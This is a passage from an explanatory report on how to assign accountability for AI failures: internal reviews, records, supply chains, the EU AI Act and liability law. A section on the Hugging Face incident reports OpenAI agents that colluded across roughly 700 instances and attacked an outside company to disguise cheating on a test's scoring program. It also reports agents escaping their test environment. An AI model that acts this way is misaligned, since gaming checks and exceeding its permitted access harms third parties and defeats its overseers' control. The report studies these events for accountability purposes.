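A company can answer most of the objection by handling discipline in a separate process run by different people. That process would begin only if there were signs of sabotage, concealment or a knowing breach of a safety rule, and it would rely on logs and documents rather than on what people had told the reviewers. The reviewers can still assign each repair to a named person with a deadline. They can also identify the people responsible for decisions by role, such as "the manager who approved the guideline", although in a small team everyone will know who that is.

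Some people who deserve a sanction will still escape it, because their own account was the only evidence against them. The company accepts this to learn about problems it would otherwise miss, and it can make such cases rarer by keeping good records.

### What an outside inquiry can add

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what its agents had done. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

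METR, an outside group, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test's scoring program worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR found that the agents could already produce them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended.

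The correction also affects which human choices the investigator should examine. Because the agents wanted to deceive the scoring program, the investigator should ask who could have removed impossible tasks and who decided what to tell the agents about scoring. The investigator should also ask who was supposed to protect the answers, which would matter even if the agents had simply wanted them. The prompt given to the agents would help, but OpenAI left it out of its own report, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

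The outsiders depended on OpenAI for almost everything:

- **Data.** The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and before the last visit they had pointed out that their data was incomplete. OpenAI then provided a fuller set of transcripts. Only on that visit did they learn that a term they had taken for a stage of a project was the name of an agent.
- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, and nearly all the transcripts came from a single week. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, explains in a summary with the same title that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.
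- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could describe the terms of the work and stated that, apart from what its report mentioned, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.
- **Goodwill.** METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It also admitted that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

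The investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

The agreed scope excluded most of the information needed to judge the people at OpenAI. OpenAI's own report covered more of it. Forlini reports that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened, and that it admitted some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An internal investigator would want to know who received those signals and what they had the authority to stop. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

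METR had already called for deeper inquiries into the worst incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also test the effect of removing parts of that data, and stage attribution could help with this. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. Interviews are also the best chance of learning who made each choice, so the company should agree to questions about decisions as well as about models.

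### Records to keep beforehand

Internal reviews and outside inquiries can use only the records that someone kept. Five kinds of record matter most for tracing the choices behind a training stage.

| Record | What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | The source, supplier and date of each dataset, and every later change | Who supplied or altered the harmful examples |
| Guideline versions | Every version, with its sample answers, author and reason for the change | Whether the labellers followed their instructions |
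| Training settings | Code, seeds, order of the data, reward, and a checkpoint before each stage | Whether engineers can repeat the run with one change |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and which test results they had seen | What the decision owner knew |
| Objections | Who objected, to whom, and what reply they received | Whether a warning reached someone who could act on it |

If a developer can't keep everything, it should prioritize records of approvals and objections. They take up very little storage, and engineers can't recreate them by retraining a model.

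If recording an objection protects employees from blame, some will object to everything, and the useful warnings will be hard to find. Requiring the decision owner to write a short reply to each objection helps the investigator see which ones were specific enough to act on. A missing objection doesn't mean everyone agreed, especially if earlier objectors were ignored.

Someone outside the teams under review should control the records, and nobody should be able to edit them without leaving a trace. When an incident occurs, that person should immediately stop any automatic deletion. Models are also evidence, and after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the prototype, encrypted it, and restricted researchers' access to it. This is a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model without destroying it, provided investigators can still run it under supervision.

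### Disclosing only the favourable results

Good records don't help outsiders if a company shows them only the flattering parts. Zhang and colleagues warned that this could happen with attribution results, and it would be easy to do without publishing any incorrect numbers. A developer could score 20 behaviours and publish the scores for only the three that its safety training had improved. It could also try several stage boundaries or random seeds and report whichever made a favoured team look best.

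A dispute about another kind of measurement shows how much a summary can leave out. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August 2026 said AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. In a private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

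Outside review helps only if the reviewers can disclose that the company withheld information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) sets out the terms for the assessment that included this calculation. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

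An earlier review had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and the company could have vetoed publication. To its credit, Anthropic removed nothing, but a favourable review is weaker evidence if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

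Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Even with better access, the public still has to rely on the evaluators' judgement. Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop from opaque judgements. She points out that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Training-stage attribution is also a new method, so a company that publishes a score should explain how it was calculated.

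Before calculating any scores, the analyst should write down the behaviours, comparisons, stage boundaries and seeds the analysis will use. Someone outside the team under review should approve the list. The company can then publish every result, or at least state how many it is withholding and why. Anyone who receives a single favourable score should ask how many others the company calculated.

### Wording a finding

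A written finding should keep the measured effect, the choices behind it and the decisions about people apart. For the pharmacy chatbot, with some further invented details, it might read:

> The chatbot gave unsafe advice in 12% of its answers about combining medicines. When engineers skipped fine-tuning, the figure was 2%. When they repeated fine-tuning with a corrected labelling guideline, it was 3%. Across five training runs with different seeds, the corrected guideline lowered the rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. The product team wrote the guideline, and its manager approved it on 3 March. The fine-tuning engineer completed every check on her list. The investigators found no evidence that she knew about the missing warnings. They could not find the labellers' complaints from before April, so they do not know whether anyone warned the product team. The head of product will explain the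 failure to the pharmacy chain. The product team will correct the guideline by 1 June, and the release manager will not relaunch the chatbot until it passes a test on medicines. The investigators have not considered whether anyone should face discipline.

This version claims too much:

> The fine-tuning team was responsible for 83% of the chatbot's dangerous advice.

The 83% is the stage effect of 10 percentage points divided by the total of 12. It compares the chatbot with one the developer would never have released, and most of it disappears when the product team corrects its guideline. Readers will also take "responsible" to mean the team was at fault, which the figure can't show.

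## Assigning accountability between organisations

A manager can order a product team in the same company to explain its guideline, but nobody has that authority over separate firms. Suppose the chatbot's developer had licensed a model from a larger company and fine-tuned it on conversations from the labelling firm, and a cloud company ran the chatbot for the pharmacy chain. Five firms would then have contributed to the unsafe advice.

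### What each firm can see

| Firm | What it controls | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | The example conversations | How they change the model |
| Base-model developer | Pretraining and general safety training | What other firms will use the model for |
| Chatbot developer | Fine-tuning and the chatbot's instructions | What was in the pretraining data |
| Cloud host | The servers and the software on them | Whether an answer about medicines is safe |
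| Pharmacy chain | The website, and whether to keep the chatbot | Nearly everything about the training |

In practice, one company often has several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* used public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations, but its map omits private deals. Some links form loops, as when data from a product's users goes into training the model that the product runs on.

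*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see of its supply chain. A firm usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. When a fault spreads down the chain, customers may notice only that their product has started to behave oddly.

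A company's limited access to other companies' work also limits attribution. If fine-tuning was the last stage, the chatbot developer can measure its effect by asking the base model the same questions and comparing the answers. It can't do this for pretraining, because the checkpoints and logs belong to another company. Since each firm can most easily measure the effect of its own work, a firm that investigates honestly may produce evidence only against itself.

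*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) is based on interviews with 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who had built a translation demonstration from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for them and expected the client who deployed the system to deal with any bias.

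Each of these positions is understandable, but if everyone holds one, nobody checks for bias. The researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common the attitude is. It did find exceptions. One company cancelled a contract because of how the customer was using its software, and several people took more interest in possible harm when they thought about their reputation or knew their users. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus compare the problem to that of Nike, which first responded to criticism of sweatshops by saying that a subcontractor ran them.

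Contracts could fill some of these gaps. The chatbot developer could require its suppliers to keep logs, announce changes to the model and help with retraining tests after an incident. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that large providers depend little on any single customer, so they can impose standard terms that disclaim legal responsibility and let them change the service at will. A small developer may have to accept those terms or do without the model.

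The firms also don't all have to do the same thing after a failure. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The pharmacy chain can stop the unsafe advice within minutes by switching the chatbot off, but only the developer can correct the fine-tuning. Both can act before a court decides who compensates the customer.

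### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act assigns duties by role, so a regulator can enforce many of them without knowing which training stage caused a problem. A provider is roughly the firm that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its work, as the pharmacy chain does.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes what these roles involve. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested the models, and give information to the firms that adapt them. That information is generic, because a developer can't predict the risks of every use. Deployers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk must follow the developer's instructions, supervise the system competently, check the data they put in, keep logs, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. If the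 pharmacy chatbot were in this class, a chain that ignored a series of complaints would breach its own duty, whatever had happened in training.

A firm can also become a provider without having developed the original system. Under Article 25, this happens if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
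- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

If the pharmacy chain used a general chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, it would become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The original provider would normally have to give it information and technical help. This requirement partly addresses Cobbe and colleagues' criticism that the draft Act placed duties on firms far down the supply chain that could never meet them. But the original provider can avoid having to help by clearly prohibiting others from turning its system into a high-risk one.

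The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a separate test for firms that modify a general-purpose model. A firm counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Fine-tuning on 15,000 conversations would use far less computing power than that.

The threshold is easy to apply but does not reliably show how much a company changed the model's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues made a model misaligned with only a few thousand examples of bad advice. A company could do the same to a commercial model without becoming its provider under the guidelines. It would still be the provider of any chatbot it built with the model, but it would have few duties in that role unless the chatbot was high-risk.

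Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also reports that a package of amendments has delayed a core part of the Act. Even when all of it applies, the Act will not give an injured customer a right to compensation, so she will need to rely on liability law.

### Compensation without fault

Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and therefore AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

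A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect. Suppose the customer followed the chatbot's advice and damaged her liver. She would have to show that she relied on the advice and that a chatbot offered by a pharmacy should not have given it. Her claim would not depend on whether the fault arose in pretraining, in fine-tuning or on the servers.

She might not win. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive also excludes pure information. The customer has a good argument that her case is different because a chatbot is software that generates its advice, but a court would have to decide.

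The customer might be able to sue more than one firm. The manufacturer of the finished chatbot is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that made it unsafe. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people. If the pharmacy chain presented the chatbot as its own product, the customer might be able to claim against the chain without finding out who trained the model. None of these firms can exclude its liability to her by contract.

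Manufacturers may still have defences. They can generally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence. A developer that fine-tuned a model on deliberately bad examples would find this defence hard to use now that emergent misalignment is a known risk.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company must find another legal route if an AI agent damages its systems.

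Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. This rule fits products like Claude Code, whose quality fell in 2026 because of changes Anthropic made after release.

Not every country will be ready on time. In Germany, the new rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Januschewsky found on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. Until Austria passes a law, customers there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can.

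### Liability for employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. If the fine-tuning engineer carelessly loaded the wrong file, the customer could sue the developer, which is much more likely than the engineer to have the money or insurance to pay. The developer would be liable even if its managers had done nothing wrong.

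Vicarious liability still requires somebody to have committed a wrong. If every employee took reasonable care, there is no wrong for which the employer can be held liable. Vicarious liability also doesn't normally extend to independent contractors, so the developer would not be vicariously liable for a careless worker at the labelling firm.

A company can therefore reduce this kind of liability by outsourcing risky work. Product liability removes much of that advantage, because the maker of the finished chatbot is liable for its defects even if a contractor introduced them. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, people have already used the problem of many hands to argue for strict liability for algorithmic systems, or for enterprise liability, which makes a business liable for the harm its activities cause.

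### When one firm can't pay

When several firms are liable for the same damage and one goes bankrupt, the law has to decide whether the victim or the other firms should bear its share of the loss.

In an invented example, a clinic's chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, and a patient suffers €1 million in damage. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the start-up that fine-tuned the model, 30% to the base model's developer, and 20% to the clinic. The start-up is insolvent and pays nothing.

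| Firm | Share | Pays if each firm owes only its share | Pays under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 50% | €0 | €0 |
| Base-model developer | 30% | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| Clinic | 20% | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| **Patient receives** | | **€500,000** | **€1,000,000** |

If each firm owes only its own share, the patient loses half of the compensation to a bankruptcy the patient could not prevent. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the full €1 million from any of the three. If the patient chooses the clinic, the clinic pays and then claims part of the money back from the base-model developer.

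The last column assumes that the two solvent firms split the start-up's €500,000 in proportion to their own shares, 30 to 20. The general formula is:

payment = total damage × firm's share / combined share of the firms that can pay

The base-model developer's share is €1,000,000 × 30 / 50, or €600,000. Not every legal system divides a shortfall this way, but the patient receives the same amount however the firms divide it.

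Under joint liability, the clinic pays 40% of the damages for 20% of the responsibility, which can seem unfair. But someone has to bear the start-up's half, and the patient had no say in the choice of supplier. The clinic could have asked whether the start-up had insurance.

The revised directive requires joint and several liability when two or more firms are liable under it for the same damage. Other laws apply joint liability to only some of the damages. In California, for example, defendants in negligence cases are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

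### Where attribution evidence matters

The customer's strict liability claim against the chatbot's manufacturer doesn't depend on which stage caused the unsafe advice. Attribution matters more in other claims:

| Claim | What a stage effect can contribute |
|---|---|
| Customer against the maker of the finished chatbot, under strict liability | Little, because the origin of the defect doesn't matter |
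| Customer against the base-model developer, under strict liability | Evidence about whether the base model was itself defective |
| Customer against any firm, for negligence | Evidence about causation, but not about carelessness |
| One firm against another, to recover part of a payment | Evidence about each firm's contribution |
| Regulator against a firm that breached a duty | Usually little |

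In the pharmacy case, the base-model developer would argue that its model was not defective because it gave unsafe advice only 2% of the time without fine-tuning. The chatbot developer could reply that the base model rarely gave usable advice of any kind.

A training stage's effect on the misbehaviour can help a court divide liability between firms, but it shouldn't by itself determine each firm's share. A company other than the one that ran the stage may have written the guideline, approved the launch or ignored complaints. Contracts matter too, since one firm may have promised to cover another's losses.

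A bankruptcy makes attribution evidence less reliable. If each firm owes only its own share, raising the bankrupt start-up's share from 50% to 70% would reduce what the patient receives from €500,000 to €300,000. Both solvent firms would benefit, and the start-up may have nobody left to defend its work or preserve its logs. A court should ask who commissioned the analysis and whether another expert could repeat it. Joint liability protects the patient if the start-up's share is overstated, although the solvent firms can still dispute how much each should pay.

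The revised directive also gives claimants some help with evidence. A court can order a firm to disclose relevant material, and can presume the product was defective if the firm refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A developer therefore can't defeat a claim just by withholding its training logs.

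### Claims that depend on fault

Negligence claims remain important for losses that product liability doesn't cover. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made these claims easier to prove by letting courts presume, in some cases, a causal link between a firm's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament. According to Stanciuc, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in October 2026, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone. The revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap, but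 it doesn't cover financial losses, businesses or harm done by a model still in testing.

An organisation might also try to blame the AI. The Dutch tax authority did this after its automated scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument, because an organisation is responsible for choosing to use such a system.

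California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). This doesn't make them automatically liable, since they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

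Attribution evidence is therefore still admissible. In California, a chatbot developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model gave dangerous advice autonomously. But it could argue that the unsafe behaviour came from the base model, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the pharmacy chain had ignored warnings. A stage effect might support the argument about the base model, but the other two need records of what people knew.

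### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. No court has yet decided the allegations below.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers the community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment, and refused to give investigators detailed information. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

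Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money to people and organisations that lost it, pay penalties of $2,500 per violation, and give up profits from those practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

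California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safety. The state can make this case without identifying which training stage caused the misbehaviour. Evidence that one reinforcement learning run had made the agents more reckless might help to explain the attack, but it wouldn't establish what the company's managers knew. Test reports, warnings and approvals would be far more useful for that.

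The suit also shows the limits of product liability. Even a European version of the case would probably fall outside the revised directive, because the main model in the attack was an unreleased prototype and the victim was a company.

### The burden on small developers

Small developers have reason to worry about strict liability. A large company can spread the cost of a claim over millions of customers, but a claim for one serious injury could bankrupt a firm with three employees, even if the firm had been careful. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code and is about to test an app with outside users, argues that the new product liability rules matter more to small Austrian software businesses than the AI Act does.

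The revised directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model for free would therefore not be liable under it if a company later built an unsafe product with that model, but the company could be. A manufacturer can also agree not to claim back compensation from a small firm that supplies it with a software component, but the injured person can still claim against that firm.

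These allowances seem sensible because they place the cost on the company that chose to sell the finished product. That company can test the model for its intended use, buy insurance or choose another model. A general exemption for small firms would be harder to justify, because the patient in the clinic example suffers the same damage whatever the start-up's size, and clinics might come to prefer exempt suppliers.

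A better criticism of strict liability is that it does little to deter a firm with almost no assets, since the firm can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might charge less to developers with good tests and records. The insurance requirement could also keep some small firms out of risky uses such as advice on medicines, which may be a reasonable trade-off for making sure that patients receive compensation.

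### Personal liability for senior managers

Some critics think making companies pay is not enough. The shareholders bear the cost, and the managers who took the risk may have left with their bonuses. A manager who could be fined or banned from the industry has a stronger reason to ask questions before a launch.

British financial regulation already works partly in this way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which certain staff at financial firms are personally responsible, alongside the firm, for meeting the regulator's standards. To hold a senior manager responsible for a breach in their area, the regulator generally has to show that they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

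The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This would make it easier to find out who should have acted, though it doesn't make managers personally liable.

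Florida went further in a June 2026 complaint, in which its Attorney General sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to people in the state, alleging reckless and wilful conduct. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. These allegations are also unproven.

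Personal liability could turn one executive into a scapegoat for a failure with many causes, much as blame fell on the safety driver in the Tempe crash. It could also discourage managers from learning about risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that careful monitoring can create evidence against a firm, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. An executive deciding whether to commission an attribution study would face the same temptation to remain ignorant.

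Personal liability is also a poor source of compensation, since few managers could pay €1 million. It works better as an addition to company liability than as a replacement. The company should compensate the patient without proof of fault, and a regulator should penalise a manager only for neglecting a duty that the company had assigned in advance. Those duties should include finding out about serious risks, so that a manager who avoids asking for test results has breached one.
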